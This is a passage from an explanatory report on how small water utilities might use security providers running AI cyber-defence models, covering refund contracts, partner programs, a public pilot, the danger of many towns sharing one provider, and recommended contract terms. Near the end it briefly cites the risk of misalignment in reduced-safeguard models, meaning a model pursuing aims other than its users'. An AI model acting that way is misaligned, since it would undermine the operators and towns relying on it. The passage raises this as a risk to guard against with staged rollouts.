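No refund satisfies both conditions, a problem that researchers who modeled security outsourcing in 2013 called *double moral hazard*. They proved that an ordinary refund contract between one provider and one customer can't solve it. Their solution requires a provider with at least two customers. If one customer suffers a breach, money moves among all the parties under the contract, so the provider can pay a different amount than the victim receives.

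In the example, the provider could pay $300,000 after a breach, with $50,000 going to the town and $250,000 to a security fund for the provider's other customers. On average, the provider's effort would then save the provider $6,000 a year and the town's effort would save the town $3,500, so both would make the effort. But a small provider might not survive such a payment, and a real town would want more than $50,000 after a breach. A state that arranged a joint contract for many utilities could check the easily visible work, for example by inspecting the device lists once a year, and rely less on the refund.

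Refunds also don't settle who repairs what. At-Bay describes its MDR as including full repair of a customer's IT environment, but a provider that will clean an infected office laptop may have no duty to fix a pump controller. The contractor may assume that the provider has already fixed it. A finding can then stay open for months because each company thinks the other is responsible. The contract should name one person for each kind of repair, and any finding still unassigned after a week should go to the town manager.

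### The rule against serving outside customers

A provider that wants to use OpenAI's Daybreak to serve its own customers has to go through OpenAI's partner program. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell their access, build it into a product for others or extend it to outside users.

It is unclear how the rule applies to the utility's part-time contractor. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, so a contractor who signs in as a member of the town's workspace and works only on the town's systems seems to comply. If the same contractor got individual access and sold scans to five towns, that would look like the outside service OpenAI prohibits, even with written permission from all five. OpenAI could clarify this with one worked example on its help page.

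The partner program has two routes. In a *product integration*, the partner puts the model inside a tool with limited functions and selected outputs. In a *managed service*, OpenAI says, trained partner staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and customers receive only the outcome. This is the arrangement in the table at the start of this section. Companies submit a form, and if OpenAI considers their work a good fit, its engineers help them build and test the service and its safeguards before launch.

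A managed service and a product integration both keep the reduced-refusal model away from people who can't judge its output. The managed service is safer for the example utility because a person checks each finding before the operator sees it. With a product integration, the operator may still have to judge the findings, just in a different interface.

Most of the partners are large. CyberScoop reported that the program included 16 major security providers, including IBM, Accenture, KPMG and Palo Alto Networks. By September, the partners' network, the Daybreak Defense Network, had announced more than 35 products and services, which OpenAI says are for enterprises. TrustedSec, a consultancy that joined in October, advises Fortune 500 companies and governments. It announced planned uses of Daybreak but no results.

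Salivio (2026), in *SonicWall joins OpenAI Daybreak for SME cyber defence*, reports that one partner, the firewall and remote-access equipment maker SonicWall, is bringing GPT-5.5 to smaller firms through the resellers that already serve them. This could reach towns that would never hire Accenture. But the attacks behind one in three ransomware claims at At-Bay in 2025 started with SonicWall equipment. That figure doesn't measure the quality of SonicWall's AI service, though a town that buys its firewall, remote access and monitoring from one company has nobody independent to tell it if the firewall is the problem.

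Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advises managed providers to define each customer's scope before adding Daybreak to a service. For a utility, the scope should list forbidden systems as well as permitted ones, since a provider used to office networks may not know that a routine scan can stop a pump.

### Anthropic's program for infrastructure

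Companies that protect industrial equipment were largely missing from Anthropic's first distribution of Mythos Preview. In May, an unnamed source described "an annoyance in the OT world" in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Dragos, which protects industrial networks, later joined Project Glasswing and used the model to look for flaws in its own monitoring platform. This is a sensible first use because a flaw in the provider's software endangers all its customers.

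On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives providers Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and threat research. The 11 founding partners are four consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five security companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber) and two industrial equipment makers (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation). They are to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

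The mix of partners is promising for water utilities. Dragos and Nozomi specialize in industrial networks, and Rockwell can test a fix on its own controllers. But the consultancies usually serve clients far richer than a town of 1,700 people. Anthropic did not specify whether partners get the models free or who pays for the computing (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*). If the partners pay, they will presumably pass the cost on to the utilities, and small ones will be the first to drop out.

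Anthropic said several partners already use Claude to fix vulnerabilities and help customers do the same, but gave no figures. It calls the program a first step, with a small group of providers, to find out which strategies are effective and practical. In the announcement, which Johnson quotes, Anthropic also concedes that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". To learn more about small operators from the program, Anthropic could require partners to report how many customers with no security staff they served and how many exposed devices those customers closed off.

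### The MS-ISAC pilot and volunteer help

MS-ISAC, the threat-sharing group for public bodies, is developing a public alternative to commercial providers. On September 3, its parent, the Center for Internet Security (2026), announced a pilot in which state and local organizations will use OpenAI's technology to find, validate and rank weaknesses and to support repairs. OpenAI says the first group will include water systems and will get guided training, hands-on help and access to Daybreak.

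Participants work with the model themselves, so this is closer to coaching than outsourcing. It still addresses the main gap, because someone with training is there when the findings arrive. The participants will vary in size, region and experience, so the pilot could show whether a town with one operator benefits as much as a state agency with a security team, but only if the results are published separately for each group.

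The announcement includes plans for guidance, lessons learned and recommendations, but not for a comparison group. With more applicants than places, the organizers could choose by lottery who starts first, then compare exposed devices, repair times and outages after three months between those towns and the ones still waiting. Without this comparison, a good result will be open to the same doubts as the insurers' figures, because the towns that volunteer for a pilot are probably the most willing to act.

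Free help from people already exists in many places. Cleaveland lists university clinics, state volunteer corps in Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio, and shared security centers that serve public bodies for free in Arizona, Texas, Oregon and several other states. In Indiana, the CyberTrack program has reached schools, libraries and local governments in most counties. Cleaveland argues that free tools alone can't solve a problem that is more about people than technology, and proposes giving shared centers early access to defensive models.

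A state center would be a particularly good host. It has a duty to small towns that a consultancy lacks, it already knows many of the region's installers, and it doesn't have to profit from a customer that can pay $3,750 a year. Volunteers and students are less suited to running a powerful model because they leave often, and someone has to close their accounts each time. They could do the visits, such as walking through a plant with the device list, while the center's permanent staff ran the model.

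None of these announcements reports a measured effect on a small operator, whether from a commercial partner, MS-ISAC or a volunteer group. The programs differ in how well they fit such an operator on paper:

| Program | Who runs the model | Who pays | Fit for a utility with one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Defense Network | Partner companies, or customers through a partner's product | The customer, under the partner's terms | Good if a partner accepts small customers |
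| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 11 partner firms | Not specified | Good technically, since some partners know plant equipment |
| MS-ISAC pilot | Participants, with training and help | OpenAI subsidizes access | Good while the help lasts |
| Shared state centers | Mostly no model yet | States and other public funders | Good where one exists |

### When one breach reaches every customer

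On July 2, 2021, a criminal group exploited flaws in Kaseya software that managed service providers use to control their customers' computers remotely. The group broke into fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers, many of them providers, and through them put ransomware on the computers of up to 1,500 businesses, most of which had never dealt with Kaseya. The Swedish grocery chain Coop closed hundreds of stores because its cash registers stopped working.

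Schools had a similar experience in 2026. Cleaveland reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Canvas, a widely used teaching platform, stole names, email addresses and private messages, and disrupted classes at more than 8,000 schools, colleges and universities. Canvas is not a security provider, but the schools were exposed in the same way because thousands of them depended on one company.

A single quiet year is poor evidence that a supplier is safe, because this danger varies widely from year to year. The insurer At-Bay tracks claims from ransomware attacks that harm a policyholder indirectly by hitting its supplier or customer. On a scale where all claims in 2021 equal 100, these indirect claims stood at 11 in 2023, when attackers exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit, and at 16 in 2024, when attackers hit CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers. They fell to 2 in 2025,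 when there was no event of that size.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between this danger and the benefits. Suppose 200 utilities each have a 2% chance of a breach in a year. On average, four are breached each year, usually at different times. If they all hire one provider, it removes that risk but has a 1% chance each year of a breach that reaches every customer. The average falls to two breached utilities a year, but all 200 are breached at once, about once a century.

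The average doesn't show how much longer recovery takes when many utilities go down at once, because repair crews are limited. If the state has five crews and each can restore one utility a day, a utility that goes down alone is back in service within a day. If all 200 go down together, the last five wait 40 days, and the utilities lose a total of 4,100 days of service.

| Arrangement | Breached utilities per year, on average | Most utilities hit by one breach | Days of lost service per year, on average |
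|---|---|---|---|
| Each utility alone, 2% risk | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One provider, 1% risk | 2 | 200 | 41 |
| Ten providers with 20 customers each, 1% risk | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| One provider with ten sealed-off groups of customers, 1% risk for the whole provider | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 |

By this measure, the single provider halves the number of breaches but causes about ten times as much lost service. Using ten providers removes most of the extra loss. Sealing off groups of customers, so that an intruder in one group can't reach the others, removes even more of it if the separation works. It often won't work completely, because the groups may share the same software, as Kaseya's victims did, or the same administrator.

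The table understates the risk of using a provider because it assumes the provider removes all of a utility's own risk, but an installer can still plug in a modem without telling anyone. If each customer kept a 1% risk of its own, the average with a single provider would go back up to four breached utilities a year, the same as going alone. The only difference would be the chance of all 200 being breached together.

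It is also pessimistic, because it assumes that whoever breaks into the provider can stop the pumps. A provider that holds only copies of settings and has no connection to the plant can still leak 200 lists of weaknesses, but the water keeps running while the towns close their exposed modems. The permissions suggested earlier for a model are right for a provider too, because restricting what the provider can reach does more to limit a shared disaster than any promise about its own security.

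The single provider would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a breach, and by then everyone would consider it safe. State officials should judge the risk of concentration by how many utilities depend on one company, which they can count today, rather than by the company's security record.

Customers of the same provider share the effects of its errors as well as its breaches. A faulty update or a wrong instruction from the model can reach 200 towns in an afternoon. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from *misalignment*, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its users intend. A provider should therefore try every automated change on a few consenting customers with spare capacity, then wait at least a day before extending it to the rest.

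### What the example utility should put in its contract

Hiring a provider is the better default for this utility, because its operator and contractor lack the skill to judge the model's findings themselves. This recommendation is based on that lack of skill because the insurers' data are too weak to settle the question. The exceptions are a town that has free help from a state center and one whose only available provider insists on permanent control of plant equipment. Such a town would do better with CISA's free scanning, a standard model and a disconnected modem.

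The provider's standard contract will probably have been written for an office, so the town should add a few terms.

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The provider receives copies of plant data and has no standing connection to the pumps | A breach at the provider can't stop the water |
| A named person must fix each kind of finding by a set date | No repair falls between the provider and the contractor |
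| The provider phones within an hour if it finds a reachable device that could interrupt or contaminate the water | The operator doesn't wait for a monthly report |
| The provider reports a breach of its own systems within a day | The town can close the weaknesses on its list before a thief uses them |
| The town keeps its own device list, controller backups and repair records | It can change providers, or carry on without one |
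| The provider deletes the town's findings 30 days after the contract ends and confirms this in writing | An old supplier doesn't keep a map of the plant |

The town will become more dependent on the provider each year, as the contractor forgets how the gateway works and the operator stops checking settings. The provider can raise its price, drop small customers or lose its own access to the model, as Anthropic's customers did in June. A yearly exercise would limit this dependence. For one day, the operator and the contractor would run the plant without calling the provider, using only the town's records, and write down everything they couldn't find.
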